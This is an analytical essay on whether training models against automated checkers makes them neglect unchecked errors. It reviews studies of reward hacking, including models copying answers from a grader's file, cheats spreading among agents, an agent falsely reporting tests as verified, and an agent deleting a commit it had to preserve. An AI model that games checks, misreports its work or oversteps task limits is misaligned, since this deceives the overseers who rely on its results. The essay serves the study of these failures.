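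Even with a seeded shortcut, one eight-billion-parameter model from another family never learned to cheat. In three smaller models fine-tuned on 2,000 examples each, a higher proportion of cheating examples made cheating appear earlier, and in two of them it also raised the final rate of cheating.

### Evidence from finished models

Developers rarely publish the strategies their models used during training, so outsiders have to infer the effect from finished models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models from four companies multi-step tasks, such as searching logs and speeding up programs, that they could solve honestly or by taking a shortcut. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. It found a file that belonged to the grader and copied the answers from it.

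The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%, and the gap appeared in all four families of tasks. The models have the same architecture and pretraining, so neither can explain the gap. After pretraining, V3 learned mainly by imitating examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's higher rate could therefore come from the rewards, from greater skill at finding exploits, or from never having imitated examples of well-behaved work. For this reason, Thaman describes the comparison as observational.

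The benchmark also counts attempts to exploit the evaluation, which aren't the same as uncaught errors because a run can contain an exploit and still produce a correct result.

Making honest work harder led to more exploits. The harder versions of the tasks had more data, tighter limits and additional checks, but offered the same shortcuts. The exploit rate rose in all 13 models. It went from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the second increase is too small to be significant by itself. We would expect this pattern if strategies compete on how likely they are to succeed and how much work they take. Closing off the shortcuts reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, which suggests that in most cases the models could succeed by doing the honest work.

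### Strategies that spread to other tasks

A model uses the same parameters for every kind of question, although the discussion so far has treated each kind as having its own set of strategies. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that the growth of a strategy on one problem depends on the answers to every other problem in training. A shortcut that training rewards on some questions can therefore also appear on questions where it isn't rewarded.

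After Khalifa and colleagues trained their seven-billion-parameter model on the puzzles, they tested it on ordinary programming problems. Among its solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated had risen from 3% to 38%. The model had cheated on the puzzles by overriding the test, but on the programming problems it wrote the expected outputs directly into its code. When the researchers penalised cheating on the puzzles, the cheating rate on the programming problems fell to as little as 15%.

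*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found similar effects between less closely related behaviours. Training a model to exploit coding rewards raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it to be sycophantic raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Training against a bias towards long answers reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%.

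Learning to hack rewards can also change a model's behaviour on other tasks. Thaman recounts that Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless examples of reward hacking and found new kinds of hacking and sometimes unrelated harmful behaviour. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an experiment in realistic training by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which models that had learned to hack coding tasks later cooperated with malicious goals and took actions resembling sabotage.

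One explanation is that models learn from human text that cheating goes with other bad behaviour. mbgsec's *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) reproduces a passage in which researchers describe adding a line to the training prompt saying that reward hacking was acceptable. They suggest that this prevented the wider misbehaviour by breaking the association. If they are right, the same shortcut can affect unchecked behaviour very differently depending on what the model associates with it. This explanation involves no limited resource, and the spread from one behaviour to others can reduce uncaught errors as easily as increase them.

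### Cheating that spreads without training

Strategies can also displace one another while a model's parameters stay fixed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Agents also received instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete.

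In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The effect partly carried over to new work. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the difference came from the conversation.

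Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and also supplies a working method. Both would shift probability from honest work to cheating. The experiments are an extreme case because honest code could never pass, and most began with a cheat the researcher had planted. But something similar happened among 100 Google DeepMind agents working on 71 mathematics problems, according to an account quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026). The agents had correctly solved 37 when one found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes they had used it to pass the other 34.

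### Whether the competition forces a trade

A model always divides all of its probability among possible strategies, and the checker clearly affects that division. The strategies compete for probability, since an answer produced by a shortcut can't also be produced by careful work. But the piece-rate explanation requires competition between care about checked errors and care about unchecked ones, and a single strategy can include both. For example, a program that keeps a user's text out of the database command can pass its tests and also be secure. Making that program more likely reduces both kinds of error, as Yao and colleagues' combined reward did.

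This account predicts that displacement will depend on how often each strategy passes, how common it is at the start and how much effort it takes. It doesn't predict that displacement will shrink as a budget grows, because the total probability stays at one even with a larger model or a longer answer.

Competition between strategies can therefore cause severe displacement, but it is a trade-off only when every strategy that does well on the checked errors does badly on the unchecked ones. Researchers could test for this by giving the model, before training begins, a few examples of a strategy that handles both. If the model adopts that strategy and passes the checks just as often, the earlier loss of care wasn't necessary.

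## Inference tokens, context and tool calls

Verifying a claim or working through another case usually takes extra tokens. For a coding agent, it may also take tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command. Developers often limit both, so using them to avoid checked errors could leave too few for avoiding unchecked ones. Among the things Wang and Huang's budget B could represent, tokens and tool calls are the closest to a worker's hours.

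### What is fixed and what varies

A model runs every token through the same layers. A model with seven billion parameters does roughly 14 billion additions and multiplications per token (one of each per parameter), whether the token is a comma or the key step in a proof. Attention adds computation that grows with the amount of earlier text, but not with the difficulty of the next token. The model can't save computation on an easy token and use it on a hard one, so 500 tokens of careless code take about as much computation as 500 tokens of careful code.

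The number of tokens, tool calls and retries a model uses can vary. A model that has used 300 tokens to make a function pass its tests can use another 300 to check whether the function exposes private data. The work on the tests interferes with the privacy check only if a cap stops the model or a price makes further tokens less worthwhile.

For tokens to make care over uncaught errors and care over visible work substitutes, the penalty per token has to rise with length, as it does when training caps the length of answers. With a constant penalty, Holmstrom and Milgrom's cross-effect is zero. Suppose answers longer than 8,000 tokens earn nothing, and that lengths vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1,500 tokens. The cap then cuts off 2% of answers if the average is 5,000 tokens, 9% if it is 6,000 and 25% if it is 7,000. Spending 1,000 tokens on uncaught errors therefore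 pushes about another 7% of answers over the cap when the visible work takes 5,000 tokens, and about another 16% when it takes 6,000. This increase makes the cross-effect positive, so the two kinds of care are substitutes.

### Where caps and prices come from

Developers set a maximum output length both in training and in use, and generation stops there even if the answer is unfinished. They can also subtract a length penalty from the reward. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes penalties that are gentler on long answers, penalties that change with the model's accuracy, and targets in the prompt such as "Think for n tokens". *ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) penalises too much uncertain reasoning on easy problems and too little on hard ones, but only when the answer is wrong, so extra care doesn't lower the reward for a correct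 answer.

Users can often set a thinking budget, but stating it in the prompt does not enforce it. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on school mathematics questions when prompted to use 256, and 735 when prompted to use 1,024. Accuracy was about the same. The method in *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* (2025) adjusts generation as it proceeds and kept at least 75% of answers within the budget.

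Coding agents usually run under limits on steps, money or time. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) allowed agents 250 or 350 steps and $3, while *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) allowed one set of agents 120 commands, $5 and 40 minutes. When these agents couldn't see how many commands they had used, they tended to spend the whole allowance exploring and submit nothing.

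Agents can fail without reaching such limits. In *AgentSWE* (2026), 20 of 60 runs with an extended budget produced no valid result, yet none of them reached the 1,500-second time limit. An agent can also stop checking its work long before it reaches any limit. One agent in *SCATE* (2026) reported its tests as verified when they covered 31% of a program's branches.

Everything an agent reads and writes also has to fit into its context, the text a model can draw on at once. Long test logs can crowd out the specification, and accuracy often drops well before the context is full. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment in which models had to find a fact that shared no words with the question. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, although developers claimed that every model tested supported contexts of at least 128,000 tokens.

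### Training under a token cap

A model trained under a token cap can keep its answers short after the cap is removed. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on mathematics using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), with caps of between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. Answers cut off before they reached a result earned no reward. After training under a 4,000-token cap, a four-billion-parameter model scored 34.8 percentage points higher than the original on competition problems when both could use 4,000 tokens. When both could use 64,000, the trained model scored 30.2 points lower, and it used about 5,000 tokens on average while the original used about 27,000.

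The trained model had not just learned to stop early. When the researchers removed its answers and added the word "Wait" to make it continue, it used about 2,600 more tokens, but its score on the competition problems at the 64,000-token limit didn't change. Its scores rose by only 3 points on science questions and 5 points on coding questions.

The loss depended on how often the cap interrupted the model. With an 8,000-token cap, training on hard problems left the model 22.3 points behind the original at 64,000 tokens, compared with 6.8 points for training on easier ones. The loss on hard problems rose to 28.8 points with an added penalty that grew over the last 512 tokens before the cap.

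Tokens can therefore be scarce for a trained model even when its user sets no tight limit, and raising the limit later may not remove the scarcity. But Zavidnyi and colleagues scored only whether answers were right, so their results don't show whether the shorter reasoning left out steps that guard against uncaught errors or only steps that the model didn't need. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) leaves the same question open for length penalties, because it also used mathematics benchmarks. The penalties shortened the answers of models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but when a penalty was too strong, accuracy collapsed once answers fell below a certain length.

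### Longer reasoning and hidden errors

*Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash made more factual errors with reasoning than without it, although longer reasoning should reduce uncaught errors if a lack of tokens causes them. The models had to recommend computer science articles from peer-reviewed journals under strict constraints. Without reasoning, they broke the constraints 66% to 75% of the time but kept to the facts. With reasoning, they broke them only 13% to 26% of the time, but more often altered the details of real articles to fit the constraints or invented articles. A reader has to look up an article to discover these errors.

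This looks like displacement, since the visible errors fell and the hidden ones rose. But a shortage of tokens is a poor explanation, because the models were less factually accurate when they reasoned for longer. The constraints were the same in both conditions, so the comparison shows the effect of reasoning, not of pressure to meet the constraints.

Other experiments varied the amount of reasoning and counted hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. In *HalluWorld* (2026), GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 4.8% both with reasoning off and at the highest setting tested, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 7.2% to 8.1%. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), GPT-5-mini's rate on a set of factual questions rose by over 15% as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. Grok-3 mini's rate fell by 4.4%. In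 *PhantomBench* (2026), gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) found a different kind of error in four models with thinking turned on. The models kept applying a constraint to questions from which it had been removed, and got at most 22% of those questions right. Raising the thinking budget from 256 to 16,384 tokens hardly changed this bias either.

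So tokens don't seem to have been the binding limit for most of these errors. More reasoning can't supply a fact that a model never learned. It might help more with errors that a model can find by working through a case, which are common in programming.

### Coding agents with more time or more steps

In *Executable but Unfaithful*, Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents different amounts of time to write mocks, which stand in for other parts of a program during a test. The 165 tasks came from real Java and Python projects. An agent can run its tests and see whether they pass, but a passing test may still miss a fault. For example, a faulty payment function might keep sending authorisation requests to the bank after the bank has approved the payment. A test would pass if it checked only the final result, but fail if it also counted the requests.

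With more time, the agents did better on the visible requirement, producing more tests that ran and passed, up to a point. But the extra time did not bring the mocks closer to the behaviour of the reference versions, which was the hidden requirement. The agents may have used the extra time only to make tests pass, or they may not have known how to make the mocks more faithful.

*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under different limits on model calls. The agents had to turn a written specification into checks that would accept any correct version of a program and reject a faulty one. A set of checks counted as faithful if it rejected a deliberately faulty version and accepted every correct version tried, including at least one the agent hadn't seen. Raising the limit from 30 to 50 calls helped two agents with open-weight models submit checks on 95% of the 100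 tasks, up from 68% and 77%. The checks they submitted didn't become more faithful until the limit rose from 50 to 80.

That is roughly what one would expect if an agent with few steps used them to get something submitted, and only an agent with steps to spare improved the hidden quality. But the step limit hardly affected how faithful the checks from GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 were, so steps weren't the scarce resource for these agents. The code the agents could see had a large effect on all four. When the example program broke the specification, they often wrote checks to fit the program, and the share of faithful checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points.

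Both studies measured quality that the agents couldn't check themselves, so they are more useful here than studies of accuracy alone. Neither repeated the tasks without the visible check, so their results don't show how much of the missing care went into passing that check instead.

### Attention within a single pass

A model can't take longer over a single token, but it does have to divide its attention among the earlier ones. Each attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier text, gives every available token a score sᵢ and converts the scores into weights:

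aᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …).

The attention weights add up to one, so a larger weight on one token means smaller weights on the rest. Suppose a token from a security instruction has a score of 5 and every other token has a score of 0. The security token gets 60% of the weight among 100 others, but only 13% among 1,000.

Attention is less scarce than this suggests. A score of 7.3 would bring the security token back to 60%. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads also divides its attention 1,024 times for each token, so one head can draw on a formatting instruction while another draws on a security instruction. Still, attention may run short on some tasks. Kutomanov cites work by Gong and Zhang, who trained small transformers to compare each item in a sequence with the one n places earlier. Attention became more spread out as n grew, which they linked to the models' limited memory.

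### Many instructions at once

The best available evidence about such a limit comes from giving models many instructions together. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark in which a model writes a business report that must include up to 500 particular words. When all 500 were required, the best of 20 models reached 68% accuracy.

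That ceiling rose quickly. Arize's 2026 rerun, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, had to use a longer list because newer models were including all 500 words. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half of a 2,000-word list. Beyond 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report, so the limit in those cases was an ordinary token cap.

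A falling score doesn't by itself show that instructions compete. If a model follows each of 20 instructions independently with probability 0.97, it follows all of them with probability

0.97^20 = 0.54.

The instructions are not competing for a shared resource, because the model still follows each one 97% of the time. If they were, that rate would fall as the list grew.

It does fall. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between 1 and 12 instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or avoiding a certain letter, and checked each one with a program. The average success rate for each instruction in a list of k was close to

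72% × 0.922^(k−1).

The models followed a single instruction 72% of the time. When given eight, they followed each one 41% of the time and all eight only 5.7% of the time. Having more chances to fail would explain a low rate for all eight together, but not the drop from 72% to 41% for each instruction.

Part of that drop came from limits on output. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had a larger output allowance, its factor rose from 0.730 to 0.877. At that rate, with eight instructions it would keep about 40% of its single-instruction success rate, instead of 11%. Asking models to plan before writing made no consistent difference.

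If following one instruction used up something that another needed, success on the first would tend to go with failure on the second. Vasileva found a negative correlation in only one of 601 pairs. This is weak evidence against a shared budget, because a model that divided a budget the same way every time wouldn't show a negative correlation either. An earlier version of Vasileva's study also tested models on images, where failures were strongly correlated. A model that misread a picture tended to fail several instructions about it, so the failures had a shared cause that wasn't a shared budget.

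Some instructions conflict with each other. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, drew lists of up to 20 instructions at random from a set of 22. The share of instructions that three models followed fell from about 96% for one instruction to between 20% and 60% for 20. But one of the 22 required valid JSON, a strict data format, which is incompatible with nine of the others. A random list of 20 includes it 91% of the time, so no model could have followed every instruction on most of the 20-instruction lists.

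Even among pairs of instructions that could be satisfied together, about 12% failed more often than the separate success rates predicted. One such pair, which asked for exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions, always failed. A model that can follow a dozen instructions has the capacity for two, so it probably combines them poorly. On lists of 8 to 20 instructions, grouping related instructions and settling conflicts raised the share that the weakest model followed by 11 percentage points.

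To avoid conflicts between rules, Kutomanov made each one replace a single word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, an older small model, could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, and its success rate dropped as the number of rules grew. This drop is better evidence of a shared limit than a drop in compliance with ordinary instructions, which can conflict.

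Kutomanov also describes an experiment by Mittal (2026) that looks more like the piece-rate story. A requirement about the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 93% to 27%. Models given more requirements met all of them less often, but repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to 90% or more. Some of the failures therefore came from losing track of an instruction rather than lacking room to follow it.

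Long lists of instructions can also hide errors from a weak checker. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Kutomanov, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues found that the measured rate of full compliance with ten instructions was 65.7% when a model judged it, but 21.3% when a program checked it.

All these benchmarks put every demand in the prompt. They can show that demands compete, but not that rewarding a model for meeting some of them makes it neglect the rest.

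### Crossing the token budget with the checker

None of these experiments varies both the budget and the checker. Researchers could vary both by training copies of one coding model under caps of 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. At each cap, one copy would learn to imitate those of its own programs that it finished within the cap and that passed a set of tests. A control copy would learn to imitate all the programs it finished within the cap, whether or not they passed, so the two copies would differ only in the use of the checker.

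The researchers would give all the copies the same new tasks, then use a security scanner and human review to count the flaws that the tests can't detect. They would have to count unfinished programs separately, because a program that stops halfway may have few flaws only for lack of code. The table gives invented results for three possible outcomes, in uncaught errors per 100 finished programs.

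| | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the checker | 40 | 30 | 25 |
| With the checker, if tokens are scarce | 55 | 34 | 25 |
| With the checker, if a shortcut spreads | 55 | 45 | 40 |
| With the checker, if care spills over | 35 | 25 | 20 |

If the model neglects unchecked errors because it is short of tokens, adding the checker leads to 15 more of them under the tightest token cap and no more under the loosest. The increase can be 15 at every cap if the model instead relies on a shortcut that passes the tests.

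The token cap has to vary during training as well as in the final test. Otherwise a model trained to stop at 4,000 tokens might gain nothing from a limit of 32,000, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that tokens had never been scarce.

The experiment would also need many programs. With 500 in each cell and uncaught errors in about 30% of them, the margin of error on the change in the checker's effect between two caps is about 8 percentage points, so the experiment could detect a change of 15 points but not one of 5. With 5,000 programs per cell, the margin falls to about 2.5 points.

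A version of the experiment without any training would take less compute. A coding agent would attempt each task under several step limits, with the tests available in only half of the runs. This would show whether having the tests makes the agent spend fewer steps avoiding errors they don't cover, though not whether training makes that a habit.

Researchers could also vary the reasoning length within a single training run. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on prompts that request a random number of thinking tokens between 0 and 4,000, with a reward that combines a safety score and a length penalty. Researchers could replace the safety score with test results and measure security without rewarding it. That run would cover the conditions with a checker, and a second run that rewarded only matching the requested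 length would cover those without one.

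## Whether models economise on effort as people do

An agent with plenty of tokens and tool calls left can still stop before it has checked its work. A person who did that would usually be saving effort. If language models do the same, the limited resource might be something like willingness to take care, and a checker would lead them to use more of it on the errors the checker can catch.

People make this trade-off because they have limited time and attention and must decide how to divide them. Suppose a worker takes 36 seconds to pack a clock, including 3 seconds spent looking for scratches. The worker packs 100 clocks an hour and could pack 109 without the inspection. If the factory pays a bonus per clock, inspecting costs the worker the bonus on nine clocks an hour.

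### What workers and teachers do

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), Hong, Hossain and colleagues looked for this trade-off in five Chinese factories that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but inspected at most 5% of the goods and didn't note who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly examined every unit.

The 126 workers each worked six to eight hours with a bonus for output above a demanding hourly target and about as long without it. Half had the bonus first. In the period without a bonus, they received a letter encouraging them to work hard, which itself raised output by about 9%. Compared with that period, the bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%, which would take a defect rate of 1% to about 1.7%.

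Nearly all of the effect came from workers whose normal pay was a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29.0% and their defect rate by 97.0%. Workers already on piece rates produced only 3.7% more, with no statistically significant rise in defects. The published version of the study, by Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), also reports a significant loss of quality only for the flat-rate workers. Piece rates may still lower quality, because in the researchers' model, workers on piece rates have already given up some quality before any bonus.

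Many other field studies found little or no loss. Hong and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hossain and List in one of the same factories, where a bonus for quantity didn't reduce quality on tasks where managers could observe it. In a well-known study, workers who fitted car windscreens for piece rates had to redo faulty work at their own expense. In experiments in Kenya and India, the Indian one by Muralidharan and Sundararaman, paying teachers for their pupils' results improved the rewarded results without harming the unrewarded ones.

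People don't always neglect unchecked errors to avoid checked ones, even though they have limited hours and get tired. It depends partly on whether anyone can see the neglected work, whether the tasks compete, and what the worker values. In *Misaligned agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) use a theoretical model to show that a firm can gain by appointing a manager who cares more than the firm does about whatever it measures badly. The manager's preference then offsets the pull of strong incentives tied to what the firm measures well.

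### Where a model differs from a worker

A model does not build up fatigue from one run to the next. It reviews the thousandth program with the same parameters as the first. Its context can fill up during a run, but each new run starts with an empty context.

A worker also sees the bonus and decides how to respond, but a model in training makes no such decision, because the gradient determines how its parameters change. A plain pass/fail reward does not penalise an answer for taking 20,000 tokens instead of 200.

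More effort means more tokens, which cost the developer money and take up the user's time. The model loses nothing by writing them unless its training or its prompt penalises them.

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on mathematics, science, terminal and software tasks, varying the setting that lets users choose how much a model reasons. They then compared effort on only the tasks that a model solved at every setting. A person told to try hard would probably still finish an easy task quickly, but the models showed no such tendency. On the software tasks that GPT-5.6-sol always solved, its average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 as the setting went up, and its model calls per task rose from 14.7 to 28.4. The researchers conclude that the setting works more like a fixed multiplier on computation than a budget that the model fits to the difficulty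 of the task.

GPT-5.6-sol also looked for answers to copy more often at higher effort settings, whereas people often copy to save work. In some of the software tasks, the project's history contained the official fix, and the model read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, the model still tried to find answers online on 68.2% of tasks at extra-high effort.

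Higher effort settings also brought more checking. On terminal tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest settings, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. The extra checking didn't always help the agent pass the external test. On a task to clean up a code repository, GLM-5.2 did more checking at maximum effort but also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit it had to preserve. It passed at a lower setting. The agents attempted each of these longer tasks only once per setting, so single reversals like this may be due to chance.

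Models tend to spend more effort on the kinds of task that take people longer. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) compared the number of reasoning tokens that two open-weight models used on six kinds of task with the time people took. The correlation across tasks was about 0.89 at low, medium and high effort settings, and the setting made little difference to the token counts. But working through a problem with more steps takes people more time and models more tokens, so the correlation doesn't show that the models economise on steps.

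### How a model could come to save effort anyway

Pretraining could teach a model to cut corners even if it has no reason to. Programmers leave comments promising to handle an error case later, and tutorials omit input checks to keep the example short. A model that learns to predict such text also learns where people tend to skip steps. If people in that text who are working to pass a test also neglect everything else, training against tests could make the model more likely to do both. The model would then be replacing one learned strategy with another, and giving it more tokens wouldn't prevent that. There seems to be no direct test of this idea.

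Training can also discourage effort through length penalties and token caps. Models that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained under a cap kept giving short answers after it was removed, much as a person might keep a habit formed under a deadline.

The most direct evidence comes from two 2026 experiments in which prompts stated a cost for taking care and researchers measured how much care the models took.

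### Paying to protect a teammate

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) introduces a game based on Holmström's theory of teams, in which a worker bears the whole burden of an effort but receives only part of the benefit. Each of two agents has a list of options with visible values. One option is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. In one example, A is worth 13, C 8, B 6 and D 2, and A is the unsafe option.

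An agent first chooses between answering an easy question of its own, which earns 0.35, and giving up 0.10 to learn which of its teammate's options is unsafe. If it chooses the second, it can then post a warning. Finally, each agent picks from its own list, earning 0.15 for the best safe option and a further 0.50 if both agents pick correctly.

If both agents pay for the information and use it well, each earns 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55. If both answer their own questions and then pick the unsafe option, each earns 0.35. If only one agent pays, it earns −0.10 and its teammate earns 0.50.

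Malenfant tested 18 models. At these payoffs, GPT-5.6 Sol paid for the information every time, Claude Opus 4.8 90% of the time, Muse Spark 1.1 51% and Fable 5 27%. Raising the price from zero to 0.40 reduced this care. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of paying fell from 100% to 4%, and its share of unsafe final choices rose from zero to 96%. Claude Opus 4.8's rate of paying fell from 100% to 13%. Muse Spark 1.1 also paid less often, but mostly because it stopped producing valid actions, not because it switched to its own question.

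Removing the reward for the team's success had a similar effect. Without it, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 never paid when the price was 0.10. These models neglected an outcome when the prompt gave them almost no reason to protect it.

In the full game, an agent's best choice depends on what it expects its teammate to do. To remove that uncertainty, Malenfant scripted the teammate so that paying always led to team success and not paying always led to failure. The agent's personal share of the team's reward, α, varied from 0 to 1, and the price k took nine values. The total team reward for two agents is 1, so paying changes the agent's own payoff by

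α − 0.35 − k.

An agent that cares only about its own payoff should start paying when its share, α, exceeds 0.35 plus the price, k. At a price of 0.10, for example, it should pay only if its share is above 0.45. Each of five models made 3,015 decisions.

| Model | Paid when it would lose by paying | Paid when the payoffs were equal | Paid when it would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
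| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2% | 79.3% | 99.5% |
| Fable 5 | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved almost exactly like the self-interested worker in the theory. Fable 5 nearly always paid, even at a loss. It understood the payoffs, since all five models answered at least 99.7% of separate questions about them correctly. In its stated reasons, it typically acknowledged that paying would earn it less but put the teammate's safety first. Those reasons may not reveal what produced the choice, but Fable 5 behaved like the manager in Chaigneau and Sahuguet's model who cares about what the incentives leave out.

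Yet Fable 5 paid only 27% of the time in the full game, where it couldn't be sure that its warning would help. A model's willingness to pay to help someone else therefore isn't fixed. Group size also affected the models differently. With ten agents, paying is worthwhile only if the chance that all nine others will pay is at least 90%, which requires each to pay about 98.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8's rate of paying fell to 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at 96%, although if the others pay at that rate, the chance that all nine will pay is only about 69%.

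Malenfant also used an automatic method to rewrite the models' prompts to raise their scores in the game. Muse Spark 1.1's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while the rate at which it paid for information fell from 51% to almost zero. The most valuable option in the original game was always the unsafe one, so the new prompts told the model to pick the next most valuable. This earned the full 1.00 without any information, compared with 0.55 for paying. Success fell to 12.5% when the unsafe option no longer depended on value, and to zero when the least valuable option was the unsafe one. Optimisation had removed the paid check because a shortcut scored better, as competition between learned strategies would predict.

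The price in this game was a number in the prompt, and paying it took a single short action. The results therefore show how models respond to stated incentives, not whether they avoid long or tedious work.

### Counting a reviewer's lookups

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, measured checking itself. The experiment builds on a simple model of a person reviewing a draft that contains an error with probability q. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, the chance of missing it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ). An error that slips through costs c minutes later, and one that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair. The total expected time is lowest at

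V = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R).

Checking isn't worthwhile if q is below q†. With κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, q† is about 0.85%. A draft with a 10% chance of an error is then worth about 12 minutes of checking. A reviewer who believes the chance is 1% will spend less than a minute on it and let errors through ten times as often as one who spends the 12 minutes.

To see whether an AI reviewer behaves this way, Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs. Each brief contained nine figures about three companies, taken from reports filed after the models' training data was collected. A draft had either no error or one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure. In its prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes of lost time, and each error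 that reached the client counted as 10 hours.

A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if the chance of an error was above 27/600 = 4.5%. In 120 reviews, the prompt stated the true error rate. At 2%, three quarters of reviews used no lookups. At 5%, 54% covered every line, and at 10% or more, all of them did. The reviewer responded to the error rate, but not gradually as the formula predicts, since 96% of reviews used either no lookups or all nine.

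This wasn't quite the cheapest policy. When Lijo limited the reviewer to one lookup, it still caught 32% of the planted errors. At an error rate of 5%, one lookup would have an expected cost of

3 + 0.05 × 0.68 × 600 = 23.4 minutes,

compared with 27 for a full check and 30 for none.

Another part of the experiment used 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30%. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer always made some lookups, and no errors reached the client. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups on average and skipped checking in 29 of the 40 reviews. A wrong figure then reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. Using the time values in the prompt, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes per draft on lookups and lost 135 minutes per draft to errors.

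The extra errors came entirely from the model checking less. Across all versions of this test, it corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews in which it looked up a line that exposed the mistake. All 16 errors that got through came from reviews in which it never looked at such a line. Warning the model to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, it described the 3% rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

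The model economised when the prompt gave it figures that made economising worthwhile, so it would be a mistake to call this laziness. If the error rate really were 3%, skipping the check would save 27 minutes for an expected loss of 18, so the reviewer acted sensibly on a false figure. In a separate test that gave it no information about the drafter's reliability, it checked every line of all 20 drafts, none of which contained an error.

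Lijo tested only one reviewer model on one kind of document, and the study could detect only large effects. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, but the drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so Lijo could not compare the two.

### Whether a checker would shift the effort

Like people, at least some models put in less effort when effort is penalised, but for models the penalty has to come from training or a prompt. Models don't tire as people do, and how much a model will give up to prevent someone else's error varies between models and situations.

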